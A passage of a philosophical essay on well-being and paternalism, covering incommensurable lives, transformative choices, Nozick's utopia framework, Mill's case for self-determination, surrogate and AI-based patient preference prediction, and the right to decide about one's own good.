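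Other philosophers, including John Broome and James Griffin, think that such cases involve vagueness. It may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, even if we count his hairs, and it may likewise be indeterminate whether the lawyer's life is better than the clarinettist's. This changes little for the young woman's parents, since a life that is not determinately better than the alternative is a poor candidate for *the* best life. Ignorance would matter more, because if one life were better but nobody could tell, there would still be a best state, and the difficulty would be finding it.

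Chang herself thinks that the lawyer's and clarinettist's careers are comparable, but that things can compare in a fourth way besides "better", "worse" and "equal". They may be *on a par*. Her example in *The Possibility of Parity* is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. In an imagined series of sculptors, Michelangelo comes first, each sculptor is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small step in creativity cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So Mozart must be comparable to Michelangelo too. The argument is uncomfortably similar to the one that plucking a single hair never makes a man bald, which leads by small steps to the false conclusion that a man with no hair isn't bald.

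Raz also gives a reason why some comparisons may be out of place. Most people would feel insulted by an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is because refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what makes a person capable of it. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than any sum, since that would mean people who put money first are acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions someone takes part in. But if Raz is even partly right, a helper who worked out exactly how much closeness the young woman would trade for achievement might misrepresent what closeness is to her.

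### Choosing when nothing is best

Sen thinks a person can reasonably choose between A and B without ranking them. His example is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, when it should have eaten from either. Likewise, the young woman has good reason to choose A or B and no good reason to choose C. Sen allows that further thought or information will sometimes rank the options, and he does not recommend neglecting it. But people often have to decide before they have finished thinking, and in some cases no amount of thought would show which option is best.

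On this view, a maximal life is good enough to choose. Satisficers go further and say that a person may settle for a life that is good enough even when a better one is available. Sen's standard does not permit that, but it only compares the available options with each other, so a maximal option can still be bad. In his example, a man can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Either choice may be maximal even though both outcomes are terrible.

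A series of maximal choices can also leave a person worse off. Suppose the young woman starts in A and moves to B, which is not worse. Later she moves to a life that scores 8 for achievement and 3 for closeness, which is not worse than B because it contains more achievement. She now has less of both goods than she had in A, although no single move was a mistake. A well-meaning adviser could have reasonably recommended each move. Broome answers that a person who chose law over music has also turned down every less successful musical career. She may reverse that decision, but she cannot sensibly stand by both choices at once. Andersson and Hsieh report that others reply that careers need continued engagement, so someone who keeps switching has misunderstood what makes a career worth having.

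If both lives are maximal, then on the argument so far the parents could pick either one. They would not be mistaken about their daughter's good, as long as they did not tell her it was the only sensible choice. But Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. The daughter may prefer choosing B herself to having her father choose it for her, even if the two lives are otherwise identical.

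Chang gives the person a larger role. She thinks that when the reasons for two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing herself to it. On this view, if the young woman commits herself to the closeness that B contains, B becomes what *she* has most reason to choose, though another woman in the same position might have most reason to choose A. Her parents cannot make this commitment for her. The idea is attractive, but a sceptic will wonder how anyone can create a reason just by willing it. Chang's claim also concerns what a person has reason to do, which may differ from what is good for her. Chang admits, too, that many people drift without ever committing themselves. "Law schools are populated with drifters," she writes. Parents who steer a drifter towards one of two good lives deprive her of much less than parents who overrule a commitment.

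### How much of a good thing people want

The scores for A, B and C rest on the assumption that more achievement and more closeness are always better. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, tested a similar assumption by asking people what levels of various goods they would choose for themselves if they could have any level. Their first study covered 2,392 people in nine regions. Their second covered 27 nations, with 6,239 people according to the published abstract and 5,650 in the accepted manuscript's analysis, which excluded those who failed an attention check.

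Participants rated their ideal happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, and the averages mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third wanted complete health, but fewer than one in ten wanted maximum happiness. The median participant wanted to live to 90 if they aged normally, and to only 120 if a pill gave them eternal youth. 29 per cent wanted to take the pill and live for ever.

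Hornsey and colleagues predicted more moderate ideals in what they call holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, because these traditions stress that good and bad experiences depend on one another. The average ideal for the self was 74 in holistic cultures and 80 elsewhere in the first study, and 72 and 78 in the second. In both studies, the median ideal lifespan with the youth pill was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere. The researchers found no reliable cultural difference in overall ratings of the ideal society, which covered qualities such as morality, equality and security, possibly because imagining a perfect society is harder than imagining one's own perfect life.

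The scales are a reason for caution. The top of the happiness scale was "only happiness, no sadness ever", which would mean not grieving when a parent died, and the top of the pleasure scale was continuous pleasure. Someone could reject both and still want to be as happy as a human being can sensibly be. The cultural difference might also reflect a habit of avoiding the ends of scales, which earlier research had found among people in collectivist nations. Hornsey and colleagues reply that the difference also appeared when people wrote in their own figures for lifespan and IQ, and that people in Indonesia and the Philippines, which are collectivist but not holistic, had some of the highest ideals. This is a fair reply, though the difference in IQ was only about three points in the second study. The national figures for lifespan with the pill are also unstable, since Peru's median was 150 years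 in one study and 500 in the other.

Whether people lived in a holistic culture explained only about 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in their ideals for themselves, after allowing for age, sex, income, education and politics. A helper therefore can't infer much from someone's culture about how much happiness or freedom she would choose. If such ideals bear on what is good for people, as subjectivists think, then maximising every good is the wrong target for most of them, and so is 75 out of 100 for the many who want perfect health. But the surveys asked about one good at a time, so they don't show how much happiness anyone would give up for freedom. C still looks like a poor life at 3 out of 10 for everything, but the example would need more care if the scores were 8 and 9.

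### Lives that change the person

Even if the young woman does have definite weights, living A or B may change them. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they tell you that you cannot understand what it is like until you try. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned any other way and changes what you care about most. She thinks having a first child is often like this. A woman who has never wanted children may become a mother and then value her child above everything she valued before.

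Choosing whether to have a child is hard partly because nobody can imagine life as a parent in advance, but it would be hard even with a perfect forecast. A woman may know that she prefers childlessness now and would prefer motherhood after having a child, and still not know which preference to use. Paul suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. This may help a woman decide for herself, but it is little help to her mother-in-law in deciding what is best for her, because the mother-in-law's curiosity about how she would turn out is no reason for her to have a child.

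Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats the problem as one of deciding for a group made up of a person's past, present and future selves. He proposes that the person take a weighted average of how good each option is according to each self's values. Suppose the young woman now gives achievement a weight of 0.6, so that A is worth 7 to her and B is worth 6. Living A would raise that weight to 0.7, and A would then be worth 7.5 to her. Living B would lower it to 0.1, and B would then be worth 8.5. If only her present values count, she should choose A. If her later values have a share *v* in the decision and her present values have the rest, A scores 7 + 0.5*v* and B scores 6 + 2.5*v*, so B scores higher when *v* is greater than a half.

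Pettigrew allows that reasonable people may give their various selves different weights, so the young woman has to decide how much each self's values count as well as how to weigh achievement against closeness. The calculation also assumes that a point of value means the same to her before and after the change, and comparing two stages of one person raises much the same problem as comparing two people. Parfit's remedy for the reluctant violinist, comparing how strongly she would favour each alternative if she had lived it, comes close to giving her later selves the whole decision. That is risky if someone else is choosing, because parents who pick B also pick the values by which their daughter will judge it. But counting only her present values would mean that nobody should ever try anything that might change her mind.

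Even if a person's values change, some lives are still better than others. C is worth 3 however she weighs achievement against closeness, so it will never be the best of the three lives while those are the only goods she cares about. Someone could recommend C to her only if they expected her to stop caring about both goods or to start caring about a third.

### One society for everyone

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks whether one kind of life would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Einstein, the Buddha, Frank Sinatra, the reader's own parents and many others. He thinks the answer is obviously no. Since different lives need different surroundings, and no society can contain every good at once, he infers that no single society would be best for everyone.

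Nozick's positive proposal starts from a thought experiment. You may create any world you like, but each of its inhabitants may leave and create a world of her own. If you design a world in which everyone waits on you, the others will soon leave. A world lasts only if none of its inhabitants would rather live in another world that would also last. The closest real equivalent, he thinks, is a framework in which the state protects people's rights and anyone may found, join or leave a community. The communities may be as strict as their members like. One might ban alcohol for its members' own good, but this would not be paternalism as Gerald Dworkin defines it, because the members consented to the ban when they joined.

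If Einstein and Sinatra need different lives, as Nozick argues, no single life will suit them both. People sometimes infer that there is no best life even for one person, but this doesn't follow, because there might still be exactly one best life for Einstein. To show that a single person has no best life, one has to rely on goods that have no ranking or on values that change.

The most obvious objection to the framework is that people who have the right to leave a community may be unable to do so in practice. A woman with no savings, whose family and language belong to her community, may have nowhere to go. Children do not choose the community that shapes what they will want, and Nozick admits that they present difficult problems. Some people's ideals also require the cooperation of others who do not share them. Someone who believes that the best life is possible only where everybody worships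 together cannot have that life in a framework that lets dissenters leave. Nozick accepts this, since he rejects the "imperialistic" utopianism that would force everyone into one pattern, while leaving room for utopians who rely on persuasion. His position is defensible as an account of what people may do to one another, but it means that the framework is not equally good for everyone.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a more generous version in *Visualizing Utopia* (2021). Everyone starts in a waiting room with doors to several different worlds, and each person can arrange in advance to come back and choose again, perhaps after ten years. This makes it easy to leave a world, but it doesn't solve Paul's problem. Someone who chose the door to constant pleasure might return after ten years with no interest in anything else, so her decision to go back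 in would be poor evidence that she had chosen well at the start.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, poses a more fundamental challenge. It describes a "common-sense utopia" rather like Nozick's, with a hundred billion happy people free to live as they like and join a wide variety of groups. Forethought argues that on most plausible moral views even this world could fall far short of the best humanity could achieve. It calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, which it places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. A single serious flaw,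 such as the mistreatment of digital minds or a mistaken view of well-being, can destroy most of a future's value even if nobody notices it.

Much of this concerns the moral value of the whole future, not how well anyone's life goes. On some views Forethought discusses, an ideal society that filled only our galaxy would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because it would leave the other galaxies unused, though its inhabitants could still have wonderful lives. But Forethought also applies the product model to individuals. On this model, someone can do well on most goods and still not have a life close to the best. For example, a person with good health, close friends and plenty of money who suffers from severe depression may be much nearer to an average life than to an excellent one.

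The argument does not settle whether there is a single best state, because its more formal part considers only moral views that rank every pair of prospects, which rules out leaving A and B unranked. The difference matters more as the number of goods grows. Each additional good makes the top of a complete ranking harder to reach, whereas in an incomplete ranking it makes either of two lives less likely to beat the other, so more lives are maximal. A narrow target makes anyone who imposes a definition more likely to miss, though it may also seem to call for someone to aim carefully. Forethought gives the example of a future full of blissful "happiness machines", which hedonists might consider nearly perfect and objective-list theorists nearly worthless. Forethought finds that there is often "no safe option" that most reasonable moral views would accept.

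In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Karnofsky reports looking for a vision of utopia that most people would at least like. He showed several hundred people online various descriptions, some his own and some taken from existing writings, and none averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The highest-scoring one let people do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else, which surprised him because most of the respondents were on the political left. This supports Nozick less than it seems to, because the description also stipulated that everyone was rich and happy and had strong friendships. Karnofsky thinks that detailed utopias sound dull, uniform and alien, while abstract ones are too hard to picture to be attractive. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of describing a utopia more than the quality of the worlds described.

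Single improvements scored much higher. "No one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict and the absence of discrimination by race or gender each averaged at least 4.5. Sen would expect this. He observes that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would probably have disagreed about the ideal society, particularly about how much to leave to markets, but that both could see that abolishing slavery would improve the existing one.

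## Whether people know their own good better than others do

Even when one option is clearly better for a person, somebody has to work out which one it is. Mill thought the person herself is nearly always best placed to do this. He accepted that she will make mistakes but thought other people deciding for her would make more. So evidence that people misjudge their own good cannot refute him by itself. It has to be compared with evidence about how well others judge it.

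### Mill's argument

In chapter IV of *On Liberty*, Mill argues roughly as follows:

1. A person cares more about her own well-being than anyone else does, except perhaps those who are strongly attached to her.
2. She has far better means of knowing her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has.
3. Outsiders who overrule her must rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and even true ones are as likely as not to be misapplied to her.
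4. So when society interferes in what concerns only her, it will probably interfere wrongly.

Mill adds that the mistakes a person is likely to make against advice are "far outweighed by the evil of allowing others to constrain him". This claim about the harm of constraint could be true even if outsiders judged the person's good slightly better than the person does.

The premise about caring explains why Mill trusted majorities on some questions and not on others. When a majority forbids theft, its members are judging how theft would affect themselves, and they are often right. When they forbid a neighbour's drinking, they are at best judging what is good for someone else, and Mill thought they often consider only their own tastes. But the premise gives little reason to stop families from interfering. Bob's wife may care about his life as much as he does, and she knows his circumstances well,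 so Mill's case against her interfering has to rest on what Bob knows about himself that she does not.

Mill also considers the reply that some ways of living have been "tried and condemned from the beginning of the world", so nobody needs to discover again that gambling and drunkenness ruin people. He answers that society has had each person's whole childhood to teach her better, and that the sight of a ruined gambler deters others. Neither point shows that society is mistaken about gambling. His premise about general presumptions supports a better answer, that gambling can ruin many people even though a particular man's weekly bet does him no harm. This answer is weaker against dangers that hardly anyone escapes.

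His argument is also stronger for knowledge of ends than of means. Bob knows better than his surgeon how much he minds an operation, but not how often it goes wrong. In survey data from 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that many people overestimated the survival rate after cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and that those who did were more likely to want it. Such a person may be right about what she values and need only a more accurate figure, which a doctor can give her without taking over the decision.

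Mill also thought that people sometimes judge ends badly. He conceded elsewhere that uneducated people are poor judges of the value of education. He thought a person's judgement deserves most trust when it rests on present experience, and much less when she commits herself irrevocably to something she has never tried.

### Predicting one's own feelings

Many choices depend on how the person expects to feel afterwards, and the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have argued that people are bad at predicting this. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies of events such as romantic break-ups and rejection by an employer. In one, assistant professors expected that failing to get tenure, a permanent post, would make them much less happy for years. Academics who had failed to get it within the previous five years were not reliably less happy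 than those who had succeeded. The researchers argued that people overlook how effectively they will come to terms with bad news. Because the professors making predictions were not the people who had been turned down, the comparison shows that the average prediction was wrong, but not which individuals were wrong.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that part of the effect came from the questions. Participants in many studies seem to have predicted how they would feel about an event but later reported how they felt in general. A woman who fails an exam may be as upset about it as she expected and still feel fairly cheerful in general. When Levine and colleagues asked specifically about feelings towards the event, people no longer overestimated how strong those feelings would be. Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied, in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*,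 that their critics had left out much of the evidence and analysed the rest badly. The two sides disagree less about duration, since Levine and colleagues accepted that people may overestimate how long their feelings will last.

An exaggerated prediction does not always lead to a bad choice. An academic who expects tenure to raise her happiness by three points is still right to want it if the gain is only one point. The error matters when it changes how she ranks her options, for example if she turns down a job she would love because she expects never to get over leaving her home town.

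Other people can sometimes supply better evidence of how a person will feel. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues had 25 female students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. A student predicted more accurately if she knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the man than if she had seen his photograph and profile. The researchers found the same pattern among 88 students about to be evaluated by a peer. Participants nevertheless believed that information about the event itself would help them more. This is awkward for Mill, because a stranger's experience can be a better guide to a person's feelings than her own imagination. But the students made the predictions themselves, using what the stranger reported, so the finding supports asking others before a decision more than letting them make it.

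The philosopher Sarah Conly has used evidence of such biases to defend coercive paternalism. However, the officials and relatives who might coerce people have the same biases, and they are predicting someone else's feelings.

### What relatives get wrong

Medical research has directly tested the outsiders Mill found hardest to exclude from judging a person's good, those closest to that person. When a patient can no longer decide, doctors usually ask a close relative what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how accurately these surrogates answer. Researchers described hypothetical illnesses to people who could still decide, asked which treatments they would want, and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates guessed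 correctly 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patients had chosen them as surrogates or had already discussed their wishes with them.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which does not fit these figures if chance means a coin toss. But a surrogate can beat a coin toss without knowing anything about the patient. If two thirds of patients want a treatment, someone who answers "yes" for everybody will be right two thirds of the time. An accuracy of 68 per cent may therefore reflect a good deal of personal knowledge or very little, depending on how evenly patients divide.

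These studies support Mill's premise about knowledge, since even a spouse of many years gets about one answer in three wrong. They cannot show that the patients are right, because the researchers treated each patient's answer as the correct one. If a patient wants CPR because she overestimates its success rate, a husband who guesses that she would refuse it if she knew the odds is counted as mistaken.

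Patients' answers can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most people's wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people practised training an AI agent to make medical decisions for them, and 9 of them revised at least one stated preference over five scenarios. One participant first rated her willingness to accept pain and cost at 5, then lowered both to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that CPR would be a burden that merely prolonged life. Because the study was small and used a prototype, it is weak evidence of how often people revise their preferences. But this participant seems to have discovered her opinion by considering a particular case, so neither she nor a relative could have reported it beforehand.

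### How disabled people rate their lives

Outsiders do especially badly when they judge lives very different from their own. In *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994) asked emergency staff how they would feel after a severe spinal injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 per cent of people with such injuries said they were. The survey could reach only people who had survived and were willing to answer, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. The staff's opinions matter in practice because emergency staff advise on treatment in the first hours after an accident.

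Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, measured mood as it happened, which made it less likely that the people with injuries were overstating their happiness. They gave handheld computers to 49 patients on dialysis for kidney failure and 49 healthy people of similar age and background, and the devices prompted them to record their mood throughout a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy. The healthy participants had expected dialysis to make them much unhappier.

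Other evidence suggests that disability does lower people's life satisfaction. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used German and British surveys that had followed the same people since before they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered little afterwards. Mood and life satisfaction are different, so Lucas and Riis may both be right. A lasting fall in satisfaction also doesn't show that the emergency staff were right, because a person can be less satisfied than she was and still be very glad to be alive.

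Philosophers disagree about how much weight the high ratings deserve. Some suspect that disabled people have lowered their standards, so that a "good" day now means less than it once did. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) provides some support for this. A colostomy diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, and some patients later have it reversed. Patients who had had the reversal rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one did. They had lived both with and without a colostomy, but they were rating life with one from memory, which may have exaggerated how bad it was.

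Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), objects to dismissing disabled people's testimony as the result of lowered standards. People don't generally think that a woman who is content with being a woman has adapted to a misfortune, so treating contentment with deafness differently assumes that deafness is a misfortune. This is a good objection to anyone who offers the adaptation itself as proof that the life is bad. An objectivist might have an independent argument, for example that hearing music is among the best things in life, but would then have to show that nothing in a deaf person's life makes up for missing it. The surveys suggest that people who have not lived such a life tend to overlook the things that make up for the loss.

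### How people restrict one another's choices

Relatives in the surrogate studies were trying to guess what the patient wanted, but someone who restricts another person's choices may have a different aim. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) had 303 people in Cologne, called "Choice Architects", decide which options a stranger, the "Chooser", would have. One menu offered €15 in six months, €2 today plus €9 in six months, or €4 today plus €2 in six months. The Choice Architects could remove up to two of the three options. They gained nothing by doing so and could send the Chooser advice instead.

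Averaged over four such menus, they removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. About 38 per cent of them never removed anything. When they restricted the menu, they judged the smaller one better for the Chooser in 65 per cent of cases and worse in 26 per cent, so most of the restrictions were well meant. One wrote, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

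Economists often justify such restrictions by *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. If the Choice Architects had been correcting for this, they should have interfered less when every payment was delayed by a week, because no reward was then immediate. They expected Choosers to be more patient in that case, and were more patient themselves, but interfered just as much. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the Choice Architects simply disapproved of impatience.

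The researchers also compared what participants imposed on others with what they chose for themselves. Participants might forbid options that they pick and regret, to save others from the same weakness, or they might project their ideals and forbid options they would not pick anyway. The results fitted the second explanation, since participants who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience on others. Opinions about actual policies followed the same pattern, with lighter drinkers, for example, more willing to support higher alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

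Participants took the Choosers' own views into account, though Mill's remarks about the public might suggest they would not. They imposed much more patience on people who described themselves as impatient and often regretful than on people who were impatient and happy about it. But when guessing what a Chooser would do, they wrongly assumed that he would choose much as they would. Patient and impatient participants therefore expected their very different restrictions to constrain Choosers about equally often. Ambuehl and colleagues call the interventions "systematically misguided", even by the participants' own aims.

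None of this shows that the restrictions were bad for the Choosers. Someone who takes €4 today and €2 later gives up €13 six months from now to get €4 today, which amounts to 225 per cent interest. Unless he badly needs the money that day, he would do better to borrow €4 from a friend. The experiment is better evidence that people make such judgements by consulting their own preferences, which will be a poor guide to the good of anyone who differs from them in ways they cannot see. Participants who never removed an option advised against impatience just as often as the others did, so they had the same opinion about what was best but left the decision to the Chooser.

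### Models that predict patients' choices

If relatives know too little about a patient and project too many of their own preferences, a statistical model might predict the patient's choices better. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), the idea dates back to 2007, and the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal in 2014. Their *patient preference predictor* would use large surveys to learn how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion, then estimate what an unconscious patient would probably have chosen.

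Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working version with machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent.

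Language models have reached similar accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 predicted about 70.5 per cent of the choices. Synthetic patients may be easier to predict than real ones, so this is weaker evidence than the Swiss result.

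Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose to go further by training a language model on what an individual patient has written or said. They have not finished testing a prototype, but they cite a study in which a model given interviews with people predicted their general attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If such results carry over to medicine, a model could predict a patient's preferences better than her husband can. That would undermine Mill's premise about general presumptions, because the model would rely on evidence about that patient in particular.

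Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma for the proposal. If a patient's messages contain evidence about the treatment she would want, her doctors can read them directly, with more context than the model preserves. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. This dilemma is slightly too simple, because the evidence can be scattered over ten years of messages, none of them informative by itself, and a model may combine it better than a tired doctor can. Marchegiani is right, though, that a fluent answer in the patient's own style would not show how little evidence supported it.

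It is also hard to check whether a prediction is right. Researchers can test a model only on people who can still say what they want, and *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) points out that illness may change those wishes radically. Patients who die cannot confirm the decision, and Earp and colleagues add that those who recover may no longer have the opinions they had before, so asking them afterwards does not settle the matter either. They reply that every method has this problem, including asking the family, and that it is sensible to compare the methods. This seems right for choosing between a model and a relative. No hospital had adopted a preference predictor in routine care when *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) surveyed the field.

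Better prediction would help most when the patient cannot be asked. It would add very little for someone like Bob, whose doctor already knows what he wants. Even a perfect predictor of his choices would reproduce his mistakes. The Swiss model predicts who wants CPR, and Meier and colleagues found in data from the same survey that wanting CPR is associated with overestimating survival. To improve on Bob's decision, a model would have to predict how his life would go under each option and how he would value it. Researchers have hardly begun to test whether models can do this. If one could, Bob could also use its forecast himself, as the students used other women's reports.

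### What a planner would need to know

A government that sets one rule for millions of people is further from Mill's ideal judge than any relative is. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) cites Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets can use knowledge scattered among many people, because prices reflect it, while central planners cannot. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) and *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman apply a similar argument to policies meant to correct bias, including nudges, taxes and bans.

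Take a tax on snacks, intended to help people who eat more than they themselves think wise. To set it correctly, Rizzo and Whitman argue, a planner would need to know

- what people really want, once their bias is set aside;
- how strong the bias is;
- how far they already resist it, for example by not keeping biscuits in the house;
- whether the tax would weaken those efforts;
- how the bias interacts with others;
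- how much all of this varies from person to person.

Correcting one bias can harm a person if another bias was offsetting it. A man may be too impatient to save but also irrationally afraid of being poor in old age, so he ends up saving about the right amount. A campaign that cured only his fear would leave him worse off, because he would save too little. Because people differ, a policy can also help most of them and still do more harm than good. If a tax makes each of 60 people better off by 3 units and each of 40 others worse off by 5, the gains total 180 and the losses 200.

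Defenders of such policies can reply that a planner does not need the ideal tax, only one that does better than no tax, and that doing nothing also has effects nobody has measured. Some harms are also so large and so widely unwanted that differences between people hardly matter. A legislator can know that going through a windscreen is bad for drivers without knowing how each of them weighs comfort against safety. This reply works well for seatbelts but less well for snacks or pensions, where the harm is moderate and people reasonably want different things. Rizzo and Whitman's list is therefore most useful as a set of questions to ask about each policy, since it does not show that planners can never answer them.

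### When it is better to defer

All these considerations can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose a person has a chance *p* of choosing rightly and an outsider has a chance *q*. A wrong choice costs the person *L*, whoever makes it, and choosing for herself is worth *c* to her. If she decides, her expected result is *c* − (1 − *p*)*L*. If the outsider decides, it is −(1 − *q*)*L*. Deferring to her is better when

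(*q* − *p*)*L* < *c*.

If the outsider is no more reliable than she is, the left side is zero or negative, so any positive *c* is enough. Mill's first three premises are reasons to think this is usually the case. His further remark about the evil of constraint implies that *c* is large.

Now suppose the outsider is more reliable, with *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.8 and *c* = 10. If an error means a loss of 50, the outsider's better judgement is worth only 5, which is less than *c*, so it is better to let her choose. If an error means a loss of 200, it is worth 20, and the outsider should decide. The two options are equally good when the loss is 100. When neither of two lives is better, as with the lawyer and the clarinettist, the person loses nothing by choosing either, and she should choose however wise her adviser is.

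The result is sensitive to *q*, which outsiders tend to estimate for themselves. A relative who thinks he is right 80 per cent of the time may be right only 68 per cent of the time, the average for surrogates. Deference would then be better at every value of *L*, but by his own estimate he should take over whenever the loss from an error exceeds 100. The 68 per cent figure measures how often surrogates agree with the patient's stated wishes, not how well they promote her good, so it is only a proxy for *q*, though people who overrule others seldom have a better one.

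An outsider could instead interfere only when he disagrees with the person. With two options and independent errors, they will disagree 38 per cent of the time, and he will be right in about 63 per cent of those disagreements. If she loses the value of choosing only when he overrules her, the expected loss of that value is 3.8 instead of 10, and his interference leaves her better off than choosing for herself once the loss from an error exceeds 38. Selective interference is therefore easier to justify than taking over completely. However, she probably does not keep the full value of choosing in the other cases, because a person whose decisions stand only when somebody else agrees with them is not fully in charge of her life.

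Mill's argument supports a presumption in favour of letting people decide for themselves, and a fairly strong one for competent adults. It does not rule out overriding them, because an outsider will sometimes be more reliable and a mistake will sometimes do great harm. If Bob's surgeon is more likely than Bob to be right about the tube, and a mistake would shorten Bob's life by years, the calculation favours operating, unless Bob has a right to decide that does not depend on who knows better.

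## The right to decide about one's own good

Bob's surgeon may understand better than he does what the feeding tube would do for him, but many people think she still must not insert it without his consent. Mill's *harm principle* is the classic statement of this view. Under it, society may use force against a competent adult only to stop him from harming others. Mill wrote that the person's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant" for force. Others may argue or plead with him, but they may not compel him. Campaigners still cite the passage in public health disputes, as in *Paternalism and Barbarism*, a libertarian reply to Sarah Conly's defence of a soda ban.

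Immanuel Kant took a similar position in a 1793 essay on theory and practice. He wrote that no one may compel me to be happy in his way, and that each person may seek happiness as he sees fit, provided he leaves others the same freedom. Kant thought a ruler who cares for his subjects as a father cares for young children is the worst despot imaginable, however kind he is. He also thought people's ideas of happiness vary too much to serve as a basis for law. This second argument is closer to a claim about knowledge, but Kant would object to a kind despot even if the despot were right about what would make a particular subject happy.

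Mill has a harder time explaining why a well-informed paternalist does wrong. He defended liberty by its contribution to human well-being and declined to rely on any abstract right. Arneson reports in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg complained that Mill therefore opposes paternalism only contingently. If leaving people alone is a strategy for making their lives go better, it can have exceptions.

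### Choosing as part of a good life

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines someone whom others guide along a good path and keep out of harm's way, without his ever choosing for himself, and asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He argues that judgement, foresight and self-control develop only through making choices, much as muscles develop only with use. He adds that a person's own way of arranging his life is best, even if not the best in itself, "because it is his own mode".

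The comparison with muscles is a weak reason to leave Bob alone, since having one decision made for him will hardly weaken his judgement. The remark about a person's own mode gives a better reason, because if the surgeon decides for Bob, the rest of Bob's life will be less his own, even if it is longer and happier.

This helps explain why some kinds of interference are much worse than others. Arneson contrasts a law requiring seatbelts with a theocracy that prescribes almost every choice in life. Both are paternalistic, but the theocracy takes away nearly all of a person's control over her life and the seatbelt law hardly any.

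However, a value that comes in degrees can be outweighed. Arneson counts autonomy as a key part of a good life, but he still thinks that "a hard coercive shove away from the bad" can improve anyone's life. Bob will make no more choices if he dies, so a surgeon who cared only about how much of his life Bob directs himself might operate. Someone might also interfere because choosing is valuable, for example by refusing to help his father with a tax return so that his father learns to manage alone. Midtgaard (2022), in *Self-Respect Paternalism*, points out that refusing a person help for her own benefit can itself be paternalistic.

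Someone who agrees with Mill could reply that directing one's own life matters most in decisions as serious as Bob's. That may be true, but mistakes in such decisions also do the most harm. The explanation also does not quite match Bob's likely complaint. He would say that the decision was not the surgeon's to make, not that she had left out one of the things that make his life good.

### Interference as an insult

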